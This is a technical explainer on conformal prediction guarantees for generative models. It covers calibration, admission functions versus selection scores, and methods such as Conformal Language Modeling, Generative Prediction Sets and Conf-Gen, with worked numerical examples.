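# Conformal prediction guarantees for generative models: how the choice of admission score matters

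## What does conformal prediction promise, and under what conditions?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model to produce a set of candidate answers instead of a single guess. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a probability chosen beforehand, such as 90%. The guarantee holds with a finite amount of data and requires no assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is. It does require a calibration set, which is a batch of labelled examples not used to train the model, and some reason to think that future cases will resemble those examples.

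*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the idea to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders in 1999. Split conformal prediction, now the most widely used variant, dates from 2002. These methods were developed for problems with one right answer, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Researchers have since applied them to language models and image generators, where a prompt may have many good outputs. Someone then has to define which outputs count as acceptable, and the guarantee is stated in terms of that definition. How useful the guarantee is depends on how closely the definition matches the quality users care about. This section starts with classifiers because the later methods build on the same logic.

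### Split conformal prediction for a classifier

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the following recipe for a neural network that takes a photograph and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. In the recipe, α is the permitted error rate.

1. Set aside n labelled photographs that the network did not train on. These are the calibration set.
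2. Score each one by subtracting from 1 the probability that the network gave to its true label. The score is near 0 when the network strongly favoured the right label and near 1 when it was badly wrong.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the calibrated threshold.
4. For a new photograph, compute the same score for every label on the list, and return every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

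The last step is possible because the score of a candidate label depends only on the network's output, so it can be computed without knowing the true label of the new photograph. A score that is available at the time of use without the reference answer is called a selection score, written s. Here a low score means a good fit. Some methods for generated text use scores where high means good, which reverses the inequalities.

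With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is exactly 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new photograph includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives 0.62 to "fox squirrel", 0.24 to "grey squirrel" and very little to anything else, the set contains those two labels.

To see why such sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, suppose we know the new photograph's true label and add its score to the 99 calibration scores, making 100. The set contains the true label exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. Leaving ties aside, this means that the score is among the 90 lowest of all 100. If nothing sets the new photograph apart from the calibration photographs, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the probability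 that the set contains the true label is 90/100.

The same reasoning shows that, in general, coverage (the probability that the set contains the true label) is exactly k/(n+1) when there are no ties, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. This is at least 1−α and at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only increase coverage.

The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration photographs, using the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, slightly short of the 90% target. The formula gives the 91st instead, which raises coverage to 90.1%. With fewer than nine calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula gives a rank higher than n. No score has that rank, so the method returns every label.

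### Exchangeability

The argument depends on the new score being equally likely to take any rank, which holds when the scores are exchangeable. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution, so that, given the collection of values, every order is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption.

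The rank argument requires exchangeable scores, but the assumption covers only the photographs and their labels. If the score function stays fixed throughout calibration and use, exchangeable cases give exchangeable scores. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states this as its first lemma.

This is also why the calibration examples must stay out of training. A network tends to do better on photographs it has trained on, so their scores would run low, the threshold would be too low, and the prediction sets for new photographs would miss more often than α allows. A team makes a subtler version of the same mistake if it compares two trained networks on the calibration set and then calibrates the better one on that same set. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a version of this as an exercise for students. The guarantee no longer holds, because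 the calibration data helped to pick the score function and the new case did not. Comparing the networks on a separate batch of data avoids the problem.

### Valid sets and useful sets

The rank argument doesn't require the score to be informative. Suppose the score ignores the photograph and gives each label an independent random number between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, which is 0.9 on average, so each label enters the set with probability 0.9. On a list of a thousand labels, the set has about 900 members and contains the right one 90% of the time, as promised. If the score is constant, every label ties with the threshold and enters the set, so coverage is 100%. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conf-Gen*, a paper on conformal methods for generative models, that the guarantee is true but vacuous when the set is the entire list.

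A better score shrinks the prediction sets without changing the guaranteed coverage. If the score ranks inputs correctly from easy to hard, the sets are small for easy inputs and large for hard ones, so their size indicates how uncertain the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that the usefulness of the sets depends mostly on the score function. A reported coverage of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without the set sizes.

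### What the probability averages over

The 90% is an average over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. The 90% is not guaranteed for every kind of photograph, which a later section discusses, or for the particular calibration set a user has collected.

Coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Each calibration set fixes a threshold, and the long-run coverage of that threshold is the share of new cases its prediction sets would cover over an endless stream. For independent draws without ties, this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and about 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose long-run coverage is below 90%. A user with 99 examples therefore has close to an even chance of getting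 a threshold that misses more often than the stated rate for as long as it is used, though usually by only a few points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples as a rough guide, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

Someone who calibrates once and then relies on the threshold for months may want a promise about that threshold. The two-level form provides it: with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the error rate on new cases is at most α. Here δ is the permitted chance that calibration itself fails. In symbols,

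P( P(error on a new case | calibration data) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Split conformal prediction can keep coverage at or above 1 − α for at least 1 − δ of calibration sets by using a higher-ranked score as the threshold. With n = 99 and both α and δ at 0.1, the Beta formula gives the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th. Only about 6% of calibration sets then leave coverage below 90%. The 93rd score would be too low, since about 12% of calibration sets would fall short. Using the 94th score raises average coverage to 94% and makes the prediction sets larger.

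The two-level form also needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent draws from one distribution and note that exchangeability alone is not enough, because the distribution of calibration scores must approach the true score distribution as n grows. Suppose 99 photographs are chosen at random from a pool of 100 for calibration, and the remaining one is the test case. The data are exchangeable, so the marginal 90% guarantee holds. But the calibration set determines which photograph is left over, so coverage given that set is either 1 or 0, and with the usual threshold it is 0 in a tenth of draws. A larger pool would not change this if only one photograph were still left over.

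### Two generalisations

In split conformal prediction, the set either contains the true label or does not, but many tasks have degrees of failure. For example, a photograph may show several objects, and the natural loss is the fraction of them that the returned set leaves out.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe in their tutorial, handles losses of this kind. Let λ be a setting that makes the output more cautious as it rises, typically by admitting more labels. The loss must have a maximum B, and it must never increase as λ grows. The procedure picks the smallest λ at which the average loss on the calibration set is no more than

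α − (B − α)/n,

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The correction is what results from charging the unseen case with the worst possible loss, B, and still requiring the average over all n+1 cases to stay within α. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the average calibration loss has to come down to 0.0991. With an all-or-nothing loss and n = 99, the bound is 9/99. Nine misses out of 99 are allowed, which again selects the 90th score, so split conformal prediction is a special case.

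Like the original guarantee, this one is marginal, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues state it under exchangeability and some mild technical conditions. It bounds the average loss, so an expected loss of 0.1 could mean leaving out a tenth of the objects every time or all of them one time in ten.

Some losses go up and down as λ changes. The share of wrong labels among those returned is one, since admitting another label may raise or lower it. Other systems have several thresholds to set at once. Learn Then Test covers both situations by treating the choice of threshold as a problem in hypothesis testing. The user first lists a finite number of candidate settings. For each candidate λ the hypothesis to refute is that its true expected loss R(λ) exceeds α. The calibration data supply a p-value, which is small when the observed average loss lies so far below α that luck is a poor explanation. For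 losses between 0 and 1, a simple choice based on Hoeffding's inequality is

p = exp(−2n(α − average loss)²)

whenever the average loss is below α, and p = 1 otherwise. Testing many candidates raises the chance that at least one passes by accident, so the procedure has to limit the probability of any false pass to δ. The bluntest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates and keeps only those whose p-value is no larger than the result. With probability at least 1−δ, every setting that survives has an expected loss of at most α, and the user may pick whichever survivor gives the most useful outputs. This is the two-level form again, and it assumes independent draws.

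The test can require a lot of data. With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1, a single candidate passes the Hoeffding test if its observed loss is at most about 0.066. With a hundred candidates and the Bonferroni correction, this threshold falls to about 0.041. With n = 99, even a candidate with zero observed loss fails, because its p-value is about 0.14. Sharper p-values and less conservative corrections partly relax these requirements. One such correction tests the candidates in an order fixed beforehand, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Even so, it's possible that no candidate passes, in which case the user must decline the task or return something trivial, such as the full list of labels.

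### Why the recipe breaks down for generated text

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) adapts these tools to language models. It begins by explaining why the method used for classifiers does not transfer.

Its fourth step runs through every possible label, and a language model has too many possible outputs for that. The model builds its output from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens. A threshold on the model's likelihood would still define a set of strings in principle, but nobody could write the set out or read it. A user can draw samples from the model, but a handful of samples isn't guaranteed to include a good answer. Learn Then Test does not remove this obstacle when it calibrates a filter over all possible outputs. Quach and colleagues therefore calibrate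 the sampling procedure itself.

The other problem is the phrase "the true label". The theorem for classifiers concerns one recorded answer, but a question or a request for a summary usually has many acceptable responses, and an open-ended prompt may have no recorded answer at all. A set that contained a correct paraphrase but not the exact reference text would count as a miss. Similar wording isn't a safe substitute for an exact match, since changing a word or two can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Quach and colleagues keep the two-level guarantee but instead require the set to contain at least one output y with A(y) = 1, where A is an admission function, a yes-or-no rule for whether an output is good enough.

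## Which parts of the procedure judge an output, and what does each decide?

A conformal method for generated text judges outputs at two points. During calibration, the admission function A labels each output as acceptable or not, and it can use a reference answer, a suite of tests or a human reader's opinion. These are normally unavailable for a new prompt once the system is in use, so what the user sees depends on the selection score s. This score may rank or filter the outputs, or determine when sampling stops.

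The admissibility check and the selection scores are easy to confuse, partly because the same measure can be used for both. In a news summarisation experiment, Quach and colleagues use ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, twice. They compare each generated summary with human-written ones to decide whether it is admissible. They also compare generated summaries with one another to discard near-duplicates, which is part of selection and needs no reference summary. Some names for selection scores add to the confusion. Quach and colleagues describe the model's own likelihood, another selection score, as a measure of "quality". Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, call their selection score an "admissibility estimator", although it only predicts admissibility and does not help define it.

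The guarantee is that the set a user receives will contain an output admissible under A at the stated rate. The selection score affects which outputs end up in the set but is not part of the guarantee, so a developer can replace the score, recalibrate, and keep the same guarantee. Changing A changes the guarantee, even if users still see the same outputs.

Shahrokhi and colleagues, who guarantee marginal coverage, tried two estimators with the same admission rules. One used only the probability that a language model gives to the prompt, and the other used a language model's internal activations. Coverage held with both, but how often the system declined to answer depended on the estimator.

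The two judgements also differ in how much work they take. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that A need not be a program that can be run on demand. Calibration requires verdicts only on the calibration outputs, and people can supply them. With 500 prompts and 20 outputs each, that could mean 10,000 verdicts. A team can reuse these verdicts with any rule that selects from the same outputs, but it still needs separate data if it tries several scores and keeps the best. Changing the admission function usually requires new verdicts.

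Some admission functions could also run on new outputs. For example, an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or label outputs, may not need a reference answer, so a developer could show users only the outputs it labels admissible. Every output shown would then be admissible by definition, without calibration, but users would know no more than before about whether the judge's labels are correct.

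### How admission replaced the true label

The term comes from Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*. One of their tasks is to find a text that settles a factual claim. For the claim that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon, the Wikipedia article on Apollo 11, on Collins or on a 2019 film about the mission would be enough. A dataset may record only one of them as correct. Ordinary conformal prediction then has to return sets large enough to contain that article, even when a smaller set would contain another that settles the claim.

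Fisch and colleagues instead start from the recorded answer and apply a rule that admits others like it. For each calibration example, they take the lowest selection score among the admissible answers (a lower score means a better fit), and they set the threshold from these minimums. The set for a new prompt contains an admissible answer exactly when that prompt's minimum score is at or below the threshold. The minimum scores are exchangeable, so the rank argument for classifiers applies to them unchanged, and the theorem holds for any choice of selection score s or admission rule A.

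Expanded admission made the sets much smaller. On a question-answering task with a 90% target, it reduced the average set from 1,246 candidate answers under the ordinary method to 198. The ordinary sets contained an acceptable answer 98% of the time, well above the target, because the method had calibrated them to include one specific answer. In the fact-checking task, the average set shrank from 13.8 sentences to 4.0.

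These smaller sets are as useful as they look only if the admitted answers are acceptable. Let G(y) = 1 mean that output y has the target quality, the property users care about. Fisch and colleagues assume that every answer the rule admits has this quality, so A(y) = 1 implies G(y) = 1. This assumption is reasonable for a rule that ignores capital letters and punctuation. It is harder to defend for a rule learned from data, and they only sketch a correction for that case.

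Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision*, reach a similar guarantee from incomplete labels. Suppose an annotator labels a photograph "squirrel", but the classifier has to identify the species. The label narrows the answer to three species, one of which is right. Cauchois and colleagues prove that if all the labels are this vague, a method guaranteed to include the right species with 90% probability, for every distribution consistent with the labels, must return at least 2.7 species on average. They therefore require only that the returned set share at least one member with the set the label allows. As with expanded admission, this guarantee holds for any score function.

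Including one species of squirrel is now enough to count as a success, even though it may be the wrong one. Whether that matters depends on the use. Cauchois and colleagues give the example of a grocery store choosing which shaving creams to stock. Each customer only needs to find the one they want, so the store doesn't need to know how they would rank the rest.

The two papers use nearly the same mathematics, but their rules can make opposite errors. Under the assumption that Fisch and colleagues make, the rule can reject a good answer (a false rejection) but never admits a bad one. In the squirrel example, the rule can admit a wrong species (a false admission) but never rejects the right one. Rules for judging free text can usually make both errors.

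Quach and colleagues applied the idea to language models by attaching an admission function to each prompt. They assume that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, that it is possible to sample from the model, and that the admission function is a "good proxy for assessing generation quality". The proof of their guarantee doesn't use the third assumption. If the admission function is a poor proxy, the theorem is still true, but it concerns a property that users may not care about. They consider the most reliable admission function to be the judgement of real users, or a majority vote of annotators with clear guidelines, though both are often costly. They also show that calibrating with a stricter rule is safe, provided that every output it admits would also pass the intended rule.

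### Kinds of admission function

*Exact match* suits short answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Quach and colleagues admit an answer only if it is identical to a recorded one, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation. A correct answer in different words fails unless the annotators listed it.

*Text overlap above a cut-off* allows variation in wording. For news summaries, Quach and colleagues require a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against the human summaries. They chose the cut-off by inspecting examples, so what counts as "acceptable" depends partly on that inspection.

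With *labels extracted by a model*, the procedure compares content instead of words. In an experiment on chest X-rays, a model called CheXbert assigns 14 labels each to the generated report and the radiologist's report. The generated report is admissible if all 14 agree. Errors about anything outside the 14 labels don't affect admissibility, and CheXbert can mislabel either report.

*Unit tests* are available for code. Shahrokhi and colleagues admit a program if it passes all the test cases for its task. This rule accepts any working solution, however it is written, but also any program that fails only on inputs the tests don't cover.

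*An LLM judge* can assess outputs that are hard to check by formula. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use one for AI agents that do web tasks such as reserving a hotel. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, so they state the guarantee in terms of the judge's assessment. The selection score in this experiment also comes from a language model, which estimates how much of the task the agent has completed.

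*A human panel* judges outputs in the same paper, in an experiment on image generators that reproduce pictures from their training data. Ten people labelled each generated image as good, medium or bad. "Bad" meant a memorised copy, "good" meant a new image that kept the original's content, and "medium" meant an image unrelated to the original. The admission score was the fraction of the panel who chose good or medium, and the guarantee bounds its expected value without any cut-off. An unrelated image can therefore get the maximum score, because the score measures memorisation and not relevance. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report the share of medium labels separately.

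### One prompt, five outputs

Suppose the prompt is a news article about a town council, and the reference summary is "The council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge until June." A language model produces the five summaries below. The admission score is ROUGE-L. To compute it here, we find the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, allowing gaps, then double its length and divide by the total number of words in the two texts. The cut-off is 0.35. The selection scores are invented, and a high score means the system favours the summary. A summary has the target quality if it correctly reports what the council decided.

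| Summary | Selection score s | Admission score | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge until July. | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| The council voted to close the bridge until June. | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| The council voted on Tuesday. | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1 | 0 |
| Drivers cannot use the crossing before June, councillors decided. | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| The bridge will stay open. | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

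Suppose calibration on other articles, with α = 0.1, gave a threshold of 0.75, and the system returns every summary that scores at least 0.75. The user then receives only the July summary. Because that summary is admissible, this article counts as a success, even though the summary gives the user the wrong month.

**Changing the selection score.** Suppose the developer switches to a score based on checking each summary against the article. The June summary scores 0.9, the one about drivers scores 0.8, and the rest score 0.6 or less. If recalibration puts the threshold at 0.7, the user receives only two summaries, both correct. This set is much better, but the guarantee is still that the set contains a summary with an overlap of at least 0.35 for at least 90% of articles.

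With the original selection score restored, raising the cut-off to 0.7 makes "The council voted on Tuesday" inadmissible. A stricter cut-off cannot raise the highest selection score among an article's admissible summaries, so recalibration either lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged. If the threshold falls to 0.65, the user receives both the July and June summaries. The claim now requires more overlap, but the July summary alone would still satisfy it.

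No cut-off solves this problem. A cut-off high enough to exclude the July summary, which scores 0.91, also excludes the June summary and leaves nothing admissible. If more than a tenth of articles had no admissible summary among their five samples, no threshold could deliver 90% coverage. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 admits the correct summary about drivers, but also the statement that the bridge will stay open.

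**Changing the admission score.** The last change keeps the original selection score but replaces text overlap with a careful reader who checks whether each summary reports the decision correctly. A now matches G on all five summaries. At the old threshold of 0.75, this article becomes a failure because the only summary shown is wrong. If similar failures among the calibration articles lower the threshold to 0.55, the user receives the July summary, the June summary and "The council voted on Tuesday". Only one of the three reports the decision correctly, and the user has to work out which. The claim is now about correctness, but the set contains three summaries instead of one. A better selection score could shorten the set again without weakening the claim.

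## How is a set of answers calibrated to contain an acceptable one?

The council example started from five finished summaries. A working system also needs rules for how many outputs to draw, which to keep and when to stop. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach and colleagues calibrate these three rules together by checking on calibration prompts how often the resulting set lacks an admissible output. Later methods mostly still aim for a set that contains an admissible output, but they build it differently, either to make it smaller or to avoid cases in which calibration fails altogether.

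### Sampling, rejecting and stopping

For each prompt, the procedure starts with an empty set and repeats three steps.

1. Draw one output from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below λ₂, or if its similarity to an output already in the set is above λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
3. After each addition, compute a confidence score for the whole set, and stop if it is at least λ₃.

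Sampling also stops when the number of draws, including discarded ones, reaches a limit. Quach and colleagues use a limit of 20. If the confidence score has not reached λ₃ by then, the user still receives whatever the set contains.

Quality, similarity and the confidence of the set are all selection scores. Quality is the model's likelihood, adjusted for length because longer texts get lower probabilities, and similarity is ROUGE-L. For the confidence of the set, Quach and colleagues try the number of draws so far, the highest quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores. In one news example that used the sum, the calibrated threshold λ₃ was 1.02, and sampling stopped at the ninth draw because the sum had passed it.

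Another news story concerned boat debris that had drifted from Japan to Oregon. The system kept the first three summaries, rejected the next three and kept the seventh. The first admissible summary came on the 19th draw. Calibration had effectively switched off the quality filter for this task, so every rejected summary was a near-duplicate.

Rejection shortens the set but can remove the output the user needed. In the council example, the July and June summaries share eight words in the same order and have 20 words in total, so their similarity is 2×8/20, or 0.8. If the July summary comes first and λ₁ is 0.75, the system discards the June summary as a duplicate. With a careful reader as the admission function, this could leave the set without an acceptable summary. Calibration accounts for such losses because it uses the set that remains after rejection.

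Loosening a filter doesn't always help. With a lower quality threshold, the system may keep a bad output that later blocks a good one. Learn Then Test can handle this because it tests each combination of thresholds separately.

### Testing a setting

Write λ for the setting (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃). Its loss on calibration prompt i is

L_i(λ) = 1 if no output y in the set has A(y) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The average loss is therefore the share of calibration prompts for which the set contains nothing admissible. To test whether the true miss rate exceeds α, Quach and colleagues use a binomial p-value:

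p(λ) = P( Binomial(n, α) ≤ observed number of misses ).

This is the probability of seeing so few misses if each prompt had exactly an α chance of being a miss. If the true miss rate were above α, so few misses would be even less likely.

Take n = 200 and α = 0.2. A setting right at the limit would miss 40 prompts on average. A setting that misses 28 has a p-value of about 0.02, so it passes at δ = 0.05 when tested on its own. It would pass with up to 30 misses. The Hoeffding formula from the first section gives a p-value of 0.24 for the same 28 misses, so the setting would fail. The binomial version is sharper because it uses the fact that each loss is either 0 or 1.

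Three thresholds with ten levels each give 1,000 candidate settings, so the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.00005. Quach and colleagues avoid this with Pareto Testing. They use one part of the calibration data to estimate each setting's miss rate and efficiency, and drop any setting that another beats on both. They order the remaining settings from most to least likely to pass, then run the fixed-order test from the first section on the other part of the data.

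Of the settings that pass, Quach and colleagues pick the one with the lowest average value of

0.5 × (number of outputs in the set) + 0.5 × (share of draws made after the first admissible output).

If the system draws ten outputs, finds the first admissible one at the fourth draw and keeps five, the weighted sum of set size and the share of excess draws is 0.5×5 + 0.5×0.6 = 2.8. The share of excess draws can never exceed 1, while the set can have up to 20 members, so equal weights in practice favour smaller sets over fewer draws. The choice of setting can reuse the calibration data because the guarantee covers all the valid settings at once.

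### How many samples does a set need?

Quach and colleagues give a toy case in which every draw has the same known probability p of being admissible. If draws are independent and the system rejects none of them, the chance that k draws all fail is (1−p)^k. To keep this at or below α, the system needs

k = ⌈ln α / ln(1−p)⌉

draws. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, six draws fail 11.8% of the time and seven fail 8.2% of the time, so a 90% guarantee takes seven.

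Real prompts differ in difficulty, which raises the number of draws needed. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but seven draws now contain an acceptable answer for 99% of the easy prompts and only 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. If every prompt gets the same number of draws, reaching 90% takes 16 per prompt.

Limiting the number of draws sets a minimum miss rate. With at most 20 draws in this example, about 12% of the hard prompts, or 6% of all prompts, never produce an admissible output. No choice of λ can lower that rate, because rejecting outputs or stopping early can only remove admissible outputs, so a target of α = 0.05 is impossible to meet. A single draw misses 70% of the time, so it is enough for any target of α = 0.7 or more. Quach and colleagues describe the same range in general terms, from the error rate of the first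 draw down to the error rate after the maximum number of draws.

Calibration may fail even when the target is above the floor. With n = 200 and α = 0.2, a setting passes the test only if it has at most 30 misses, or 15%. If the model's miss rate is 18% with all the draws it is allowed, the target is attainable in principle, but calibration would succeed only about one time in six. More calibration data would narrow the gap between the 15% cutoff and the 20% target.

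When no setting passes, the method returns a null result. The system cannot show a user every possible text, so it has to decline every prompt, including easy ones, unless the developer accepts a higher α, allows more draws or uses a better model.

### The 2023 experiments

The original tests used models that are now outdated. LLaMA-13B answered TriviaQA questions with 32 examples in its prompt, a fine-tuned T5 model with about three billion parameters summarized news articles, and a small image encoder joined to GPT-2 wrote X-ray reports. Quach and colleagues set δ at 0.05 and repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data.

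The average miss rate stayed at or below the target on all three tasks. This agrees with the theory, although the two-level guarantee requires more than a low average. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on likelihood gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted draws, averaged over the attainable range of α.

### SCOPE-Gen filters in stages

SCOPE-Gen, by Kladny and colleagues (2025), passes generated answers through a sequence of filters. According to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, each filter has its own threshold, and the method calibrates each threshold on a separate part of the data. It can therefore calibrate the thresholds one at a time instead of jointly.

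The disadvantage is that errors compound across stages. Suppose one stage draws the samples and two more filter them. If each stage keeps an admissible answer 95% of the time given that the previous stage did, all three succeed only 86% of the time. A 90% guarantee requires each stage to succeed about 96.5% of the time, and splitting 600 calibration prompts among the stages leaves only 200 for each. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, who developed a competing method, argue that this makes the final sets unnecessarily large.

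They make the same criticism of *Conformal Language Modeling*, but it doesn't fit that method well. Quach and colleagues test settings of all three thresholds together, and split the calibration data only to order those settings before testing them.

### Generative Prediction Sets predict the number of samples

In Generative Prediction Sets, Shahrokhi and colleagues fix the number of draws for each prompt before drawing anything. The method has four steps.

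1. For each calibration prompt, draw up to M outputs and record K, the position of the first admissible one. If there is none, set K to M+1.
2. Use a predictor trained on separate prompts to estimate f(x), the probability that a single draw for prompt x is admissible. Put this estimate into the toy formula to get an initial number of draws, q(x) = ⌈ln α / ln(1−f(x))⌉.
3. For each calibration prompt, compute the shortfall max(0, K − q(x)). The correction c is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest shortfall.
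4. For a new prompt, draw q(x) + c outputs. If this is more than M, abstain.

The set contains an admissible output exactly when the number of draws is at least K. The rank argument for classifiers therefore gives a marginal guarantee, however poor the predictor is.

In the earlier example with α = 0.1, a perfect predictor gives initial values of 4 draws for the easy prompts and 22 for the hard ones. If M is 25 and c is 2, the system makes 6 draws for the easy prompts and 24 for the hard ones. If c is 4, the hard prompts would need 26 draws, which exceeds M, so the system abstains on them and still answers the easy ones. The original method cannot abstain on only some prompts.

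Shahrokhi and colleagues compared the two methods with M = 25. They tightened α for their method so that both had the same two-level guarantee with δ = 0.05. For example, a target of 0.2 became 0.176 on MATH, with 1,250 calibration problems, and 0.123 on MBPP, with 113. The table shows how often each method abstained when GPT-4o-mini generated the answers, averaged over 100 trials. For the original method, this is the share of trials in which no setting passed. The ranges cover four stopping rules. The new method's predictor is the version that uses a language model's internal activations.

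| Benchmark | Original, α = 0.2 | New, α = 0.2 | Original, α = 0.25 | New, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82–91% | 4% | 16–32% | 0% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 90–92% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 94–96% | 99% | 48–62% | 27% |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 100% | 56% | 100% | 50% |

The largest differences occur near the sampling limit. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute part of the original method's difficulty to its filters, which can discard correct answers. But on MATH at α = 0.2, that method found no valid setting in 90% of trials even with rejection switched off. Their method abstained on 97% of problems when its predictor used only the probability of the prompt. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from recognising which prompts to decline.

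Learning to do so takes additional labelled data. Shahrokhi and colleagues think the MBPP predictor did poorly because it had only 150 training problems, compared with 2,500 for the MATH predictor.

The coverage figures also need care, because they count an abstention as a success. When the method abstains, it formally returns the set of all possible texts, which contains an admissible one. On DS-1000 with α = 0.3, reported coverage was 78% and the abstention rate was 44%, so 34% of prompts received a set that contained a working program. Since 56% of prompts received a set, only about 61% of the sets users would see contained a working program, although the target was 70%.

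When both methods answer nearly every prompt, the difference in the number of draws is modest. On MATH at α = 0.25, the original method averaged 16.6 draws when it counted draws and rejected duplicates, and the new one averaged 10.9. (These figures assume that the published results swap the columns for draws and set size, since some sets would otherwise contain more answers than were drawn.) At α = 0.5, the original method used fewer draws, averaging 2.0 to the new method's 2.9.

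These experiments also test models newer than LLaMA-13B, namely Phi-2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o-mini. Better models need fewer draws. On GSM8K at α = 0.3, the new method averaged about 18 draws with Phi-2, 13 with Llama 3 8B and 1.5 with GPT-4o-mini. With the instruction-tuned version of Gemma on MATH, both methods abstained on almost every problem at every α from 0.1 to 0.5. Predicting the number of draws doesn't help when the model so rarely produces an admissible answer within the limit.

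### Conf-Gen uses one threshold

Conf-Gen, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, generalises conformal risk control to generated outputs. For question answering, it draws answers until the highest likelihood score so far exceeds a single threshold λ, so a higher λ means more draws. It then removes duplicates.

Let A_i(λ) be the admissibility of the result for calibration prompt i, and let γ be the target. With a yes-or-no admission function, A_i(λ) is 1 if the result contains an admissible answer, and γ is 1−α. Calibration picks the smallest λ for which

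average of A_i(λ) ≥ γ(n+1)/n,

and the expected admissibility for a new prompt is then at least γ. With n = 200 and γ = 0.8, this requires 161 successes, which leaves room for 39 misses. The binomial test in the original method allows only 30. The gap reflects the difference between a marginal guarantee and a two-level guarantee at δ = 0.05.

Conf-Gen also requires that raising λ never make the expected result worse, given the thresholds that calibration selects. This is a weaker form of monotonicity than in ordinary conformal risk control, where raising λ must never make the result worse for any individual prompt. Suppose a system queries a series of increasingly capable models and returns the first answer whose score exceeds λ. A stronger model will sometimes get a question wrong that a weaker one got right, so raising λ can turn a success into a failure. Conf-Gen allows this as long as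 expected admissibility doesn't fall. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is harder to verify formally in such cases, so the guarantee depends on a further assumption about the models and prompts.

Admissibility can also be graded, for example by the quality of the best answer in the set or, as in the image experiment described earlier, by the share of a human panel that approves. The guarantee then applies to mean admissibility, as in ordinary conformal risk control.

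Calibration also applies when the output is not a set. In one experiment, a chatbot asks for clarification until a language model rates the question as clear enough. A conversation is admissible if its final question is unambiguous, so calibration controls how often the question is unambiguous when the chatbot answers.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compared Conf-Gen with the original method on TriviaQA, using LLaMA-13B and the same length-adjusted likelihood score. They report that both methods met their guarantees and that Conf-Gen returned shorter lists of answers at most values of γ, so it also made fewer calls to the model. They attribute the improvement to the use of one threshold. If both methods ran at the same nominal rate, Conf-Gen's weaker marginal guarantee would explain part of the improvement, because that guarantee allows more calibration misses. The test also shows little about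 how the two methods would compare on newer models.

The sampling limit still matters because no finite λ qualifies if fewer than 161 of the 200 calibration prompts have an admissible answer within the permitted draws. The system must then abstain on every prompt, and the framework counts those abstentions as admissible.

### Posterior sampling returns one answer

A user given a set of ten or more answers has to find the good one. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, instead calibrate the distribution from which a system draws a single answer. A second language model rates its confidence in each claim in a response, assuming the earlier claims are correct. The product of these ratings is the response's selection score. The system draws only from responses that score at least τ, and calibration sets τ so that the expected loss,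 such as the chance of including a false claim, is at most α.

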